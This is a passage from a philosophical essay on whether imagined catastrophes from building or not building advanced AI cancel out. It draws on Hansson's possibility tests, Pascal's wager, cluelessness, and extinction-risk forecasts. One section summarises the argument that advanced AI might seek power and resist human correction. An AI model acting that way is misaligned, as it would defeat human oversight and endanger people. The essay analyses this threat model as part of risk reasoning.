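Against a promise, one looks for an equally plausible harm instead, and concludes that we should not do *A*.

One argument against nanotechnology was that it could produce insect-sized flying robots, which armies could use to attack. Hansson answers that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, and that rival states might be less likely to go to war if they could reliably see what the other was doing. It's debatable whether better intelligence reduces the risk of war, but so is the warning's assumption that more efficient weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

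People who fear the robots could then point out that terrorists might use them as well. Others could reply that robots which gather intelligence would make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to resolve the dispute. He likes the test because it gets people to analyse the argument and its assumptions carefully. In this example, they end up discussing what armies and terrorists would do with tiny robots, which is a better question than whether something terrible could happen.

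### The test of alternative causes

Here one asks whether something equally bad is just as plausible if we don't do *A*:

1. *A* can lead to the bad result *B*, so we should not do *A*.
2. However, without *A*, a bad result *B′* is no less plausible than *B* is with *A*.
3. It is at least as urgent to avoid *B′* as to avoid *B*.
4. Therefore, we should do *A*.

*B′* can be the same harm as *B* or a different one. When it is the same, step 3 is unnecessary.

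Hansson's example is the "nano divide", the worry that nanotechnology will increase inequality between people who have access to it and people who don't. The world already has similar divides in sanitation, food technology, medicine and computing. Any useful new technology will probably create one too, including whatever governments would fund instead of nanotechnology, so the worry is not a reason to reject nanotechnology in particular.

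The test applies to promises too. Some people supported nanotechnology because it could provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater. Hansson replies that nobody knew which technology, if any, would do this, and biotechnology might do it first. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would solve the problem, the hope of cheap fresh water is a reason to support science in general. The hope that superintelligence will find a universal vaccine has the same weakness, unless somebody can say why other research, including research with weaker AI, is less likely to find one. Supporters of superintelligence might answer that it would speed up every field at once. That would be a relevant difference, but they'd have to argue for it.

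### Cancelling a warning does not reverse it

The last line of both tests is too strong when bringing about the good result is only as urgent as avoiding the bad one, and Hansson corrects it in a footnote. In that case, the counterargument removes the reason against *A* without providing a reason for *A*. He adds that the same correction applies to the other versions of the tests.

Suppose we judge undiscovered toxic effects and better cures to be equally plausible and equally important outcomes of the devices that carry drugs to an organ. The argument for stopping the research then fails, but that doesn't give hospitals a reason to start using the devices. That decision still depends on what the devices cost, whether they work, and what happened in the trials.

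Critics of AI warnings often skip this step. They observe that people can imagine disasters both from building advanced AI and from not building it, and conclude that we should build it. If the disasters are equally bad and nobody can say which is more plausible, this observation cancels both the warning and the argument that we must build AI to survive. That would justify disregarding both possibilities, but not claiming that AI will probably save us.

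A critic could reply that once the catastrophic risks of building AI and of not building it cancel out, AI's ordinary benefits are enough to justify building it. This is a fair argument, but it also has to count ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and fraud.

To justify building AI, and not just cancel the warning against it, the critic has to show that the good outcome is more important or more plausible than the bad one. Kaplan claims in his Persuasion essay that it is more plausible, but his list of dangers that AI might help with shows only that humanity faces many dangers.

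His example of a deadly virus uses both of Hansson's patterns, though he doesn't mention Hansson. He appeals to alternative effects when he says that the AI which could design the virus could also develop a vaccine, and to alternative causes when he says that the danger is "just as real without it". Together these claims imply that AI would greatly help people who make vaccines but hardly help people who make viruses. That could be true, perhaps because skilled people can already make dangerous viruses and the slow part is developing a vaccine. But showing that it is true requires biological evidence, which he can't provide by swapping one word for another.

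### Two sentences that decide nothing

The dispute about AI often comes down to two sentences, "AI could destroy humanity" and "lack of AI could destroy humanity". As they stand, neither includes a mechanism, a probability or any evidence. If people use the first as a reason not to build advanced AI and the second as a reason to build it, both are mere possibility arguments, and both fail Hansson's tests:

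| Argument | Alternative effect | Alternative cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity, so we should not build it | AI could save humanity from something else | Without AI, a pandemic, a war or an asteroid could destroy humanity |
| Lack of AI could destroy humanity, so we should build it | Lack of AI could save humanity from AI | With AI, humanity could still die out, because of AI or because of a threat that AI fails to stop |

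Extinction is equally bad in every case, so this is the situation Hansson's footnote describes. The two arguments cancel, so together they don't change how much reason we have to build AI.

"Gene editing could destroy humanity" and "lack of gene editing could destroy humanity" both sound about as convincing as the sentence about AI. "Lack of telescopes that search for asteroids could destroy humanity" is a better argument than any of these, because we know what these telescopes do and how an early warning would help.

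AI can save humanity from extinction only if something else would otherwise have caused it. "AI could save humanity" and "lack of AI could destroy humanity" are therefore largely the same point, and a critic who makes both has not given two separate reasons to build AI.

### How a warning gets past the tests

Most people who warn about AI would say they can offer more than a one-sentence warning. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, describes opposed possibility arguments of the kind Hansson discusses as weak and preliminary, because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete, but suggests they may be useful as steps towards more complex arguments. On this view, the right response to a cancelled warning is to ask whether someone can support it with a more elaborate argument.

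Hansson illustrates the rebuilding with a conversation about smoking. One person tells a smoker that cigarettes could kill them. The smoker replies that thousands of things could, including eggs, meat and milk if one believes the newspapers, and nobody can give up all of them. This is a good reply to the bare warning. The first person then answers that the dangers of those foods are uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die early from smoking. The smoker's reply no longer works, because there is no comparable figure for eggs.

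Adding a probability to a warning helps only as much as the evidence behind it. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, recalls an influential 1975 report that predicted about one nuclear meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten meltdowns, or one in 1,500. The prediction was about 13 times too low, even though engineers understood the technology well. Somebody who turns "AI could destroy humanity" into "there's a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity" still has to pass the tests if the 10% only expresses worry, because another person can make up a 10% chance that lack of AI will destroy humanity.

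A warning can also withstand the possibility of an opposite outcome by explaining how the harm would happen. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) splits the argument into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People can dispute each premise separately, and anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say which one is false. The second premise still needs a reason. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that supplies one. The argument is that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power as they pursue their goals, they might obtain it, and this could lead to catastrophe.

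Kaplan's swap is much harder with an argument like this. Suppose the claim is that a system would take power from people because power is useful for almost any goal, and that people could not then correct it. If we replace "destroy" with "save" in the conclusion, the explanation no longer supports it, because a system that pursues the wrong goals and can resist correction has no particular reason to protect anyone. The critic would have to restore the symmetry by describing a different mechanism, by which AI prevents some other catastrophe, and providing similar support for it.

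This doesn't make the warning true. The assumptions about power-seeking might be wrong, and Kaplan, who denies that computers have goals of their own, thinks they are. He might be right, but he is objecting to a step in the mechanism, so he no longer needs the swap. The hopeful side can rebuild its argument in the same way, by naming a specific threat and explaining how advanced AI would stop it when other tools would not.

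People can also defend a warning with specific evidence. A warning that someone could use AI to make a weapon is only a possibility until people measure how much the AI helps. If an experiment found that beginners with AI completed many more of the difficult steps than beginners without it, the harm would be more plausible with AI than without it, and the test of alternative causes would no longer defeat the warning. If the two groups did equally well, the critic's case would be stronger.

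Some possibilities deserve more attention than others, even when we have no mechanism or probability for them. Hansson mentions criteria he proposed in 1996 for recognising serious cases: whether the thing is new, whether its effects have no limits in space or time, and whether it interferes with complex systems that are in balance. Superintelligence would be new, and if it caused a catastrophe, the damage might have no limits, whereas people have always lived without superintelligence. This difference is real but modest, because a future without superintelligence could still contain other new technologies, and an engineered pathogen could also spread everywhere. The criteria help us decide which possibilities to investigate first, but not which catastrophe is more likely.

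### Do the tests depend on hidden judgements of plausibility?

Both tests require the opposite outcome to be "not less plausible" than the original one. This looks suspicious, because Hansson designed the tests for cases where nobody can give probabilities, and plausibility seems to mean the same thing as probability.

Hansson anticipates the objection. He says the condition holds if the opposite outcome is at least as plausible, or if we can't tell which is more plausible, so nobody has to rate the outcomes to use the tests. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing about bare possibilities when they have information that favours one side. In the conversation about smoking, for example, it prevents the smoker from bringing up eggs and milk again after hearing the figures.

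This answers the charge that the tests need probabilities, but they still need some judgement. We think the warning about the pistol survives because pulling the trigger is more likely to kill the visitor than to save his life. That comparison of plausibility is easy, but it's much harder with AI. People who find the argument about power-seeking convincing will say it makes catastrophe more plausible than rescue, while people who reject it will say they still can't tell which is more plausible. The tests can't settle this disagreement, because we have to judge which outcome is more plausible before we can apply them.

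The condition about urgency also involves a judgement, this one about values. Suppose the harm of not building AI is that everyone now alive eventually dies of age or illness. Someone who cares only about people alive today might consider that as urgent to prevent as human extinction, but someone who also cares about later generations probably would not.

A general rule that excludes speculative scenarios from decisions would avoid all these judgements, but Hansson argues against rules of that type in his 2016 chapter. What we can safely ignore differs from one decision to another, so a rule that always excludes a certain kind of information will sometimes exclude something important. This counts against the second premise of the speculation objection if critics apply it to every scenario without looking at the details. It counts equally against a rule that every imaginable catastrophe must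 influence the decision, because some possibilities are irrelevant to the choice.

Critics of AI warnings can easily miss that Hansson's tests treat two outcomes whose plausibility we can't compare in the same way as two outcomes we know to be equally plausible. That is reasonable if the aim is only to stop someone from drawing a conclusion from a bare possibility. But two risks don't necessarily cancel out just because we can't compare them, since one may still be greater than the other.

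## Do the imagined catastrophes on each side cancel out?

People have argued about opposed possibilities since the seventeenth century, when the French mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended belief in God as a good bet. His wager became the standard example of a choice decided by a small chance of an enormous outcome. The best-known reply, that some other god might punish the same belief, is the oldest form of the symmetry objection. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when that reply succeeds, but their answer depends on probabilities, which Hansson's tests are designed to avoid.

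### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that believing in God is in your interest even if God probably doesn't exist. Decision theorists analyse such a choice by calculating each option's expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin toss that pays you $10 for heads and costs you $1 for tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1), or $4.50, so you should take the bet.

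The same method gives this table for belief in God:

| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Some finite value | Infinite |
| Do not believe | Some finite value | Some finite value | Finite |

Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so believing has the higher expected value whether the chance that God exists is 50% or one in a trillion. The wager therefore needs almost no evidence. Hájek and Jackson point out that a large enough finite reward would have the same effect on every actual person who thinks God might exist, because there are only finitely many such people, so one of the probabilities they assign must be the lowest. A critic can therefore compare AI warnings to the wager even if nobody thinks extinction is infinitely bad.

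### Other gods

The philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could reason the same way. Craig Duncan develops this objection in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, both beliefs have infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other. Unbelief still has only finite value, but unbelievers can respond by adding a possible god who saves only people who don't believe in any god. Every option then has infinite expected value, and the wager no longer favors belief over unbelief.

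Duncan calls this objection "ambitious" because it requires only that the god who favours unbelievers has some probability above zero. He thinks it fails, and uses a lottery to explain why. An urn contains a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One ticket wins if you draw a black marble, the other if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinitely valuable, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet everyone would choose the first. A method that can't distinguish the tickets needs to change, and any change that lets it distinguish them will also let a believer answer that the Christian god is more probable than the one who favours unbelievers.

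Duncan's own repair replaces infinity with *H*, a finite number so large that earthly costs and benefits hardly matter beside it. Let *c* be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, *s* the probability of a god who saves only unbelievers, and *f* the earthly advantage of not believing. Christian belief is the better bet if *c* − *s* is greater than *f*/*H*. Since *f*/*H* is practically zero, Christian belief is the better bet if *c* is even slightly larger than *s*.

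A more modest objection remains. The believer now has to show that *c* is larger, and Duncan thinks nobody can. Scripture is evidence for the Christian god, though Duncan considers it weak. On the other side, it would be less unfair for a god who left so little evidence to reward people who withheld belief for lack of evidence than to reward people who believed anyway. Duncan thinks both gods have a probability far below 1%, and that humans can't judge such small probabilities finely enough to say which is larger.

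Critics of AI warnings usually offer the ambitious version, that the two risks cancel out. Kaplan's swap shows at most that the opposite outcome has some chance. To cancel the warning, he would have to show that the two outcomes are equally likely. Even the modest version would require him to show that nobody can tell which is more likely.

### A remedy that might be catastrophic too

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that he found three parts in every version of the principle: a harm, a standard for how much we must know about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. In the version he called the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and its mere possibility is enough to require the remedy. He objected that, for all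 anyone knows, the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. According to a passage quoted in *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, he concluded that a catastrophic effect can't rationally compel us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy won't have catastrophic results.

Like Hansson's tests, Manson's condition defeats both the bare warning about AI and the bare argument for building it, since advanced AI is also a remedy that nobody knows to be safe. If we applied the condition to every remedy, however strong the evidence of danger, we could hardly ever act, because we almost never know that a large policy won't end in disaster. It makes more sense as a reply to people who can show only that a catastrophe is possible.

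Some people respond by asking for more evidence before precaution applies. Turner and Hartzell argue that the more evidence the principle demands, the less often it covers cases of scientific uncertainty, which people invented it to handle. Anyone who wants precaution about AI therefore has to choose a standard of evidence between "it could happen" and "scientists have established that it will".

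Manson illustrated his objection with climate policy. Emissions cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring to power militarist regimes that could start a nuclear war. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003), a chapter in the *Cambridge Companion to Pascal*, uses a similar example. Suppose a plausible model of the atmosphere predicts that global warming will wipe out humanity unless people burn far less fossil fuel. It seems that we should cut back drastically, whatever we have to give up. Now suppose a plausible economic model also predicts that the cuts will lead to global economic collapse, then nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

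The example in the *Companion* resembles Manson's but is harder to answer. Manson's chain only has to be possible, whereas the chapter's example involves imagining a plausible model on each side. If we had two such models, we couldn't dismiss either as made up and would have to compare them.

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early draft for a workshop on climate ethics, argues that the imagined catastrophes in the climate case don't cancel out once we stop treating extinction as infinitely bad. If the loss were infinite, cutting emissions and not cutting them would both have an infinite expected loss, and we couldn't choose between them. But the loss of humanity would be enormous and finite, so it matters how likely each option is to cause it. Scientists have a well-developed account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet and good evidence that higher concentrations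 are more dangerous. Nobody has comparable support for the claim that emissions cuts would lead to nuclear war. Rendall concludes that high emissions are much more likely than cuts to do permanent damage.

### Do AI warnings have the structure of the wager?

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben first argues that if AI has a plausible chance of destroying humanity, and this would be an infinite loss, then the risk outweighs any finite benefit. He finds this argument "extremely credible". But he then adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built AI and so couldn't survive some other threat. In his view the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building AI. Hájek and Jackson cite the article as an argument that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but that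 is only the first step of Leben's reasoning.

Leben counts only catastrophes that pass a threshold of plausibility. This excludes scenarios like that of the German chemist who sued in 2008 to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But once two catastrophes pass the threshold, Leben no longer asks how probable they are. If extinction had a 30% chance with AI and a 1% chance without it, and both figures passed the threshold, he would still treat them as cancelling out. Duncan's lottery illustrates this mistake. Leben also says that whether humanity needs superintelligence to survive is an empirical question, and he calls his own view of how plausible this is "only a personal credence".

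Other critics dismiss AI warnings by comparing them to Pascal's wager. On his blog, Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow describes appearing at events with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Doctorow says Bengio insisted several times that the possibility of AI doing horrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take measures, which struck Doctorow as a version of the wager. But he also describes Bengio as very certain that AI is about to become superhuman and do those things unless people bring it under control. If Bengio is that certain, he may be badly wrong, but he isn't relying on a tiny probability.

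The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that concern about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade. Their answers included 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth worrying about because the future is so large. The author's own guess is about 1%, which is still an ordinary probability. Acting on a modest chance isn't Pascalian reasoning. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you've forgotten which day, you might reasonably drop in for a one-in-seven chance of getting some.

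These were informal conversations with people who had chosen to work on the problem, so they are weak evidence of how high the risk is. But the probabilities in more systematic surveys aren't Pascalian either. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about one in 260, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

For comparison, Hájek and Jackson describe a truly Pascalian case that Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. One proposed reply is that for every such mugger there could be another who would reward Pascal equally for refusing. This works because Pascal knows nothing that favours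 either mugger.

The essay's reply shows that people who put the risk at 1% or 10% aren't reasoning like Pascal, but it can't show that their estimates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor compared the warning to Pascal's wager because they think such percentages have no proper support. Someone who believes the true chance is one in a billion will still see a wager in what Bengio considers an emergency. They disagree about the evidence, and the comparison doesn't help settle that.

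Some people argue that reducing existential risk matters more than anything else because the future might contain septillions of people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* says this future is the part of the argument with a tiny probability, and a high risk of extinction soon makes it even less likely. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future lives, but the commenter agrees that a 10% chance of extinction would matter even without counting those lives. A reader of the original post suggested instead that a typical person's influence on the risk is vanishingly small. That might matter to someone choosing a career, but much less to a government or a group of governments, which can influence the risk far more.

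### When can we treat two possibilities as equally likely?

The claim that the catastrophes cancel often rests on the idea that if we have no idea which is more likely, we should treat them as equally likely. Philosophers call the general rule the principle of indifference. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Greg Novack says roughly that if you have no more and no less reason to believe one thing than another, you shouldn't believe it more or less than the other. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, then under the principle you shouldn't favour heads or tails.

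The principle can give conflicting probabilities when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. Novack defends it against a well-known example about a factory that makes square plates with sides between 0 and 2 inches long. If you know nothing else about the next plate, its side seems as likely to be under 1 inch as over, so each gets 50%. But its area lies between 0 and 4 square inches, and you have no reason to prefer any of the four one-square-inch bands, so an area under 1 square inch gets 25%. Any plate with a side under 1 inch also has an area under 1 square inch, and vice versa, so you have given the same event two probabilities.

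The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose we claim to know nothing, so we give every possibility the same probability. If the possibilities are that humanity dies out or survives, the chance of extinction is 50% with AI and 50% without it, and the risks cancel. But we could instead list three possibilities with AI: AI kills everyone, something else kills everyone, or humanity survives. The chance of extinction is then 67% with AI and still 50% without it. Nobody should believe any of these numbers. In this example, whether the risks cancel depends on how we list the possibilities.

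Many philosophers respond by giving up the principle. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks this goes too far, since medical researchers, for example, use a similar assumption to interpret trial results. She asks where we can safely use the principle, and distinguishes two situations.

In simple cluelessness, each possibility has an exact mirror image. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could lead to the dictator in the same way. You have no reason to think either story likelier, so you should give them the same probability, and they cancel out in the expected value of your choice. Greaves doesn't claim that the real consequences balance out. If an action has many independent effects, some good and some bad, the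 size of their total tends to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of their number.

This explains why we can ignore most imaginary disasters. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, remarks that people who make real decisions about risk, such as nuclear safety engineers, can't spend time on the "what-ifs" that philosophers invent about gods with strange motives. On Greaves's account, they lose nothing by leaving out what-ifs that have mirror images.

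In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one option will have better consequences and different reasons to think the other will, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The arguments on each side rely on different facts, so they aren't symmetrical. Greaves says no plausible principle requires us to treat a claim as 50% likely whenever the arguments for and against it are inconclusive.

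*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the symmetry objection may be weaker still, because even stories that look like mirror images might not cancel out.

Both situations occur in the dispute about AI. Building AI might change who is born and so lead to a dictator, but not building it might do the same, so these stories cancel. The argument about power-seeking has no such counterpart, because not building AI doesn't create anything that could seek power. A natural pandemic or an asteroid could strike a humanity without advanced AI, but that danger isn't a counterpart either, because it depends on separate evidence about how often these disasters happen and how much AI would help.

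People sometimes overlook that a scenario on one side has a counterpart on the other. In the climate example, emissions cuts lead to nuclear war by causing a depression, but warming could also lead to nuclear war by causing crop failures and mass migration. If we can't tell which is more likely, the two war scenarios cancel out, and the direct effects of warming matter as much as before. Similarly, someone might say that without AI, humanity could die in a nuclear war that AI diplomacy would have prevented. But a race between states to build AI could also start a nuclear war.

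### Comparing the two risks

Let *p* be the chance that humanity dies out this century, from any cause, if people build advanced AI, and *r* the chance if they don't. Extinction is equally bad either way, so if *L* is the size of the loss, the expected loss is *p* × *L* with AI and *r* × *L* without it. The difference is (*p* − *r*) × *L*, so the two risks cancel out only if *p* equals *r*. This comparison leaves out AI's effects on anything other than survival.

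The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| Case | *p* (AI built) | *r* (AI not built) | Which option is safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risks | 3% | 3% | Neither |
| Separate ranges, *p* higher | 3–10% | 0.5–2% | Not building |
| Separate ranges, *r* higher | 0.5–2% | 3–10% | Building |
| Overlapping ranges | 1–10% | 0.5–4% | No verdict |

When the ranges are separate, we can be very unsure of both numbers and still know which option is safer. In the second row, *p* could be as low as 3% or more than three times that, and *r* is even less certain in relative terms. But the lowest value of *p* is one percentage point above the highest value of *r*. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point means an expected loss of 80 million lives. So not knowing the exact risk on either side doesn't imply that the risks cancel. The third row is just as possible in principle,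 and anyone who believes it has a strong argument for building AI.

When the ranges overlap, comparing the chances of survival doesn't settle whether to build AI. Building it is safer by 3 percentage points if *p* is 1% and *r* is 4%, but more dangerous by 9.5 points if *p* is 10% and *r* is 0.5%. Greaves considers several rules for people whose beliefs span a range of probabilities. A liberal rule permits an option unless another is better under every probability in the range, so it would permit both building and not building. A stricter rule permits an option only if no other is better under any of them, so it would permit neither.

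Leben's conclusion depends on the risks cancelling out, which is different from our being unable to say which is larger. Suppose engineers find a safety measure that lowers *p* by 0.1 percentage points. If both risks were exactly 3%, this would make building AI the safer option. With the overlapping ranges, it would only change the range for *p* to 0.9–9.9%, and we still couldn't say which option was safer. Similarly, any net ordinary benefit would be enough to favor building AI if the risks were equal, but a small one isn't enough when the ranges overlap, because it might be tiny compared with a 9.5-point increase in the risk of extinction.

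Some people would rather settle on a single number than leave the question open, and Greaves allows that they may be right. One way to get that number is to average the estimates, weighting each by how much we trust its source. Rendall's example is fire insurance. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that one adviser is right to put the risk of your house burning down at one in 10,000, and a 40% chance that another is right to put it at one in 1,000. The average risk is 0.046%. If the insurance would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire, its expected value is $230, so you should buy it for $200 even though you think the lower estimate is probably right.

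Someone who puts 60% trust in a sceptic's estimate of 0.5% and 40% in a pessimist's estimate of 10% would get a *p* of 4.3% by the same averaging. So thinking that the sceptics are probably right is no reason to use their number. But *r* must be averaged too, and including a pessimist's estimate of the risk from pandemics or nuclear war would raise it. The result also depends on the weights, and people will disagree about those.

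Overlapping ranges can also be misleading, because *p* and *r* share many causes. A war or a pandemic that could kill everyone without AI might also do so with it. Suppose *r* is somewhere between 1% and 4%, advanced AI would halve that risk, and AI itself adds a 3% chance of extinction. Then *p* is about 3.5% if *r* is 1%, and about 4.9% if *r* is 4%. The two ranges overlap, but *p* is higher than *r* throughout. Overlapping ranges leave the question open only if a high *r* can occur together with a low *p*.

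The modest many-gods objection resembles the overlapping case, since Duncan also concludes that we can't tell which probability is larger. But he thinks both of his probabilities are far below 1%, and no experiment could narrow them down. With AI, the difference might be several percentage points, and people can investigate it by testing how AI systems behave, estimating how often deadly pandemics occur, and asking whether weaker AI would protect us from them almost as well.

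## What catastrophes could follow from not building advanced AI?

Anyone who thinks it is more dangerous not to build AI has to say what would kill humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, without it. The psychologist Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, warns that people who follow the precautionary principle too strictly could block technology they later need to avoid extinction. But he adds that if people adopt technologies that could cause extinction, even tiny risks add up over a long enough time. Because there is a general worry about each choice, we have to look at particular threats.

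Three questions matter for each threat. Could only superintelligence remove it, or would weaker AI or some other technology be enough? Would a delay of some years expose us to it? Would it be existential, or a terrible loss from which people could recover?

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Kaplan's list of threats begins with an asteroid strike. An asteroid ten kilometres across probably caused the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. Astronomers have worked out the paths of most large asteroids without advanced AI. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the share at 95% for asteroids more than one kilometre across. The chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, and most would be far too small to kill everyone.

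Supervolcanoes are a better example for Kaplan, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, they are about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. But humans survived the enormous Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could wipe us out.

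We can also estimate an upper limit on the total natural risk of extinction, including risks nobody has discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on how long our species has survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, so the risk is probably lower still. The longer record of the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

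Modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that bands of hunters weren't, so these limits could understate the risk somewhat. But if the risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, delaying AI by 20 years would expose humanity to only about a 1 in 43,500 chance of natural extinction. Natural disasters are a reason not to give up new technology permanently, but they give us little reason to rush AI.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

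People have lived with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering for less than a century, so a long record of survival tells us little about those dangers. The best-known estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with the median forecasts of the superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament:

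| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 1% | 16.67% |

Ord's figures cover a longer period and include permanent disasters that leave survivors, so we'd expect them to be higher. But these differences can't explain why his figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' total is much larger than the sum of the rows above it because it comes from a separate question.

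Experts on these risks are closer to Ord. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs faster science against its dangers, uses the tournament's forecasts to calculate the yearly risk of extinction once somebody can engineer a pathogen that could kill everyone. The risk is 0.00016% a year (about 0.016% a century) based on the superforecasters' answers, and 0.02286% a year (about 2.3% a century) based on the experts'. The two groups disagree partly about how bad an engineered pandemic would be. The superforecasters' answers imply that it would lead to extinction 0.2% of the time, and the experts' imply 3.9%.

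An engineered pandemic is therefore the strongest example of a disaster that AI might prevent, but superintelligence may not be the only way to prevent it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update written almost four years after his book, Ord describes several simpler defences. Sequencing machines could find an unknown pathogen in waste water or airport air before anyone falls ill. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop it spreading indoors. Vaccines also arrive much faster now. Before Covid, the record was ten years, but several Covid vaccines were ready within one. Ord also expects language models to increase the danger, because they help more people learn how to make a pathogen. Delaying advanced AI would delay its help against engineered pandemics, but it might also slow the spread of that knowledge.

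Nuclear war could kill billions of people, mostly through famine, if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight that crops need. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team of scientists that estimates a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, and another that expects much less smoke. Ord knows of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow.

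Ord thinks the nuclear danger has risen because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals is nearing its end, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace work has withdrawn. None of these problems seems to come from a lack of intelligence. AI might help diplomats check that countries keep to a treaty, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also list military escalation among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

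A nuclear war could start in any year, so a delay does matter here. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but only a 0.001% chance that they would cause extinction. If AI could prevent nuclear war, delaying AI would mostly increase the risk of a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

Kaplan also mentions runaway climate change. Ord thinks the existential risk from it has fallen since he wrote his book. Even without advanced AI, emissions are well below the worst projections, and scientists have ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

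### How much of this risk would AI remove?

A large background risk is a reason to build AI only to the extent that AI would reduce it. Ord estimates that AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the total risk and everything else for about 6.7. By his figures, even an AI that eliminated every other risk would add more risk than it removed, unless people first made it much safer than he expects.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, against roughly 0.6% for all other causes. But their figure for AI includes futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. After the tournament, some of them answered another question, which assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The comparison is rough because the later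 question didn't require AI to be the cause.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives some idea of whether experts expect AI to protect us from other disasters. In it, AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for all other causes.

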